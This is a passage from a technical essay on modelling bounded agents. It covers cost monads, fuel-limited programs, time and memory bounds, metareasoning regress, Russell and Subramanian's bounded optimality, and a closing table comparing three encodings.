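C + Σ c_k × ⌈R/T_k⌉ ≤ R,

provided that no interruption is already waiting when the agent starts and the processor is never idle before the agent finishes. The agent with six candidates needs 35 steps. If a 2-step interruption can occur every 10 steps, the smallest R is 45, since 35 + 2 × 5 = 45. The agent may therefore miss its deadline of 40, although the proof that it takes 35 steps is correct. With five candidates it needs 29 steps and finishes by step 37.

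Memory use combines differently from running time. Two 10-step computations run one after the other take 20 steps, but if each needs 10 memory cells and releases them afterwards, 10 cells are enough for both. Dall'Olio therefore combines stack depths by taking the maximum, whereas an additive cost monad would give 20 cells. Calf can't simply replace addition with the maximum, because its rules for combining costs don't allow 10 combined with 3 to equal 10 combined with 5, and the maximum of each pair is 10.

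### Deciding how long to think

In all these examples, the modeller chose the budget. An agent that sets its own budget also uses steps to decide how much thinking is worthwhile. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) argues that this leads to an infinite regress, because each level of reasoning about the computation below it requires computation of its own. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes the regress as a repeated choice between accepting the current action and performing another computation, after which the agent faces the same choice again.

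A theory can penalise computation and still leave some of it uncounted. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) accounts for an agent's uncertainty about how long an algorithm will run and how good its output will be, but acknowledges that calculating the necessary probabilities is itself computation.

The expiring option shows that a better stopping rule can take too long to compute. Suppose the agent scores the expiring candidate and two others, and m is the higher of the other two scores. If it goes on to score the remaining three, it can expect a score of 3/4 + m⁴/4, so it should take the expiring candidate if that candidate's score is higher. If the arithmetic took no steps, this rule would be worth 0.85, slightly more than the 0.847 of the rule with a fixed threshold of 5/6. But scoring three candidates and making one comparison takes 16 steps. Squaring m twice, dividing by 4 and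 adding 3/4 takes four more, and comparing the result with the expiring candidate's score takes another. The agent therefore doesn't find out that it should take the candidate until step 21, just after the candidate has disappeared.

No run of a bounded program contains an infinite regress, because each level takes at least one step. A program with 40 units of fuel goes through at most 40 levels. The open question is what justifies stopping at one level instead of another. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) includes this regress among the paradoxes that a theory of bounded agents has to resolve.

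Russell and Subramanian resolve the regress by comparing whole programs. V already includes the steps a program spends deciding when to stop, so the best program may use a crude stopping rule without having to justify it while running. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) instead stops the regress by accepting sub-optimality at the highest level.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, follows the regress through all finite levels and beyond. The resulting model describes how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions, and the agent chooses the option it perceives as best. A modeller can therefore consistently represent limited rationality while assuming an optimal choice. But the model doesn't give the agent a procedure for choosing, since no program with finite fuel can work through infinitely many levels.

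For Markov decision processes, a common class of planning problems, Lin shows that taking planning time into account is at most polynomially harder than planning with an algorithm that ignores it. Even so, Lin describes optimal metareasoning in general as impractical in the abstract and turns to approximations. An agent with a deadline would usually do better with a threshold that its designer worked out in advance, which moves the work of deciding how long to think from the agent to the designer.

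### A complete model of oneself and the world

A limit on memory rules out a complete model of a larger world. An agent with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, too few to distinguish the states of a mail hall that takes 1,000 bits to describe. A time bound alone may not rule out a complete model, because reading the input may not count towards the bound. In a cost monad, an agent can receive the entire state of the world as input and examine it without a tick. But in a language where each instruction uses one unit of fuel and reads one number, an agent with 40 units of fuel can read at most 40 numbers.

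An agent that is a program can refer to its own text exactly, as DupocBot does, and the text may be short. But the agent generally can't simulate its own run to the end before it acts. It can therefore know its program without knowing its next action, a distinction the idealised agent never has to make.

The type World still describes an agent outside its world, because the function next takes the agent's action as an input and State doesn't include the agent's memory. To describe an embedded agent like Emmy, a modeller could replace next with a function of type State → State and store the agent's program and memory in the state. Type theory allows this, but the action is no longer a separate input. To ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, the modeller has to decide which other state to compare with the actual one. The difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant raise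 for an agent reasoning about its own action therefore remains, whatever the agent's budget.

Once the agent's memory is part of the world, other things can change it. Dall'Olio's bounds assume that nothing else writes to a variable the analysis tracks while the function runs, and they don't cover threads that interfere through shared memory. Suppose the agent keeps a count of its remaining steps in memory, and another process resets that count to 35 after every comparison. The agent will continue as long as it has candidates, even past step 40. The proof of its time bound assumes that its memory is private, but can't establish that this is true of the world.

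### Results in the limit

A cost monad can remove this assumption for a particular program. The bound of 6m − 1 steps for m candidates holds for every m, including six. The explicit bounds of Mannucci and Thuro have the same form, but polynomial-time types do not remove the assumption. Fuelled text can settle what happens in a single run, but many general theorems about program text hold only above a threshold. One of these is the bounded form of Löb's theorem, whose threshold nobody has calculated.

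Russell and Subramanian suspect that strict bounded optimality is too demanding to allow many general results, so they also define asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, l on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine.

This weaker standard makes it possible to build a universal program that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, and keeps the best recommendation so far. For the mail sorter this means running nothing, then A, then A again, then C. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the best sequence on the original machine is worth 0.25. The universal program is worth only 0.16 there, the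 same as A alone, because C wouldn't finish until second 11. On a machine four times as fast, it is worth about 0.55. The asymptotic guarantee is correct, but it doesn't determine which program to install on the machine one already has.

An exact bound can mislead by looking more certain than the estimates behind it. For example, a figure of 35 steps may depend on an estimate of 5 steps per score. If a score really takes 8 steps, the figure is wrong, but running time still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. This is why asymptotic claims remain true under many changes of machine and cost model.

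A modeller can often avoid false precision by leaving step counts as variables. If scoring a candidate takes s steps and comparing two scores takes 1, choosing among six candidates takes 6s + 5 steps, which is within a limit of 40 if s is at most about 5.8. Five candidates are within the limit if s is at most 7.2. These bounds determine whether the agent can finish on a given machine, and they show how much error in the estimate of s it can tolerate.

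### Bounded agents and unbounded proofs

The agent's resource bound doesn't apply to the modeller's proofs about the agent. Those proofs use infinite sets, classical logic and as much time as the mathematician needs, which might seem to make the theory rely on an unbounded reasoner, but the agent doesn't have to carry them out.

The designer's calculations can also be short. For a general distribution of deadlines, Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best sequence of n rules in time proportional to n²L, where L is the total running time of the rules. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3, … up to 40 units of time, n²L is about 1.3 million. The designer runs the algorithm once, before the first letter arrives.

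The objection is stronger when the agent itself has to use the result, as an agent that searches for proofs does. It also has some force against the designer, who is a bounded agent in the same world. If the mail changes every hour and finding the best program takes a day, the program is out of date before anyone installs it. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent whose program is too small may have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. Design then becomes part of the agent's own deliberation and counts against its budget.

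### The five assumptions under each encoding

| Idealised assumption | Cost monad | Type that guarantees a bound | Program text with fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows all logical consequences | Left: an uncounted function can decide anything | Removed, except for answers stored in the program | Removed, except for stored answers, which a length limit restricts |
| Deliberation costs nothing | Moved to operations without ticks | Left for single decisions by polynomial-time types; removed by explicit bounds if the basic charges are right | Removed if the instructions have realistic charges |
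| The world waits | Left by a budget alone; moved to uncounted work if the world advances with each tick | Left: the type contains no changing world | Removed if the world advances with each instruction |
| The agent has a complete model of itself and its world | Left: the agent can receive the whole state as input | Left unless the type also limits memory | Removed for worlds too large to read within the budget, but the agent usually remains outside the world |
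| Results hold only in the limit | Removed when someone proves an explicit bound for the program | Left by polynomial-time types; removed by explicit bounds | Removed for single runs; left in many general theorems |
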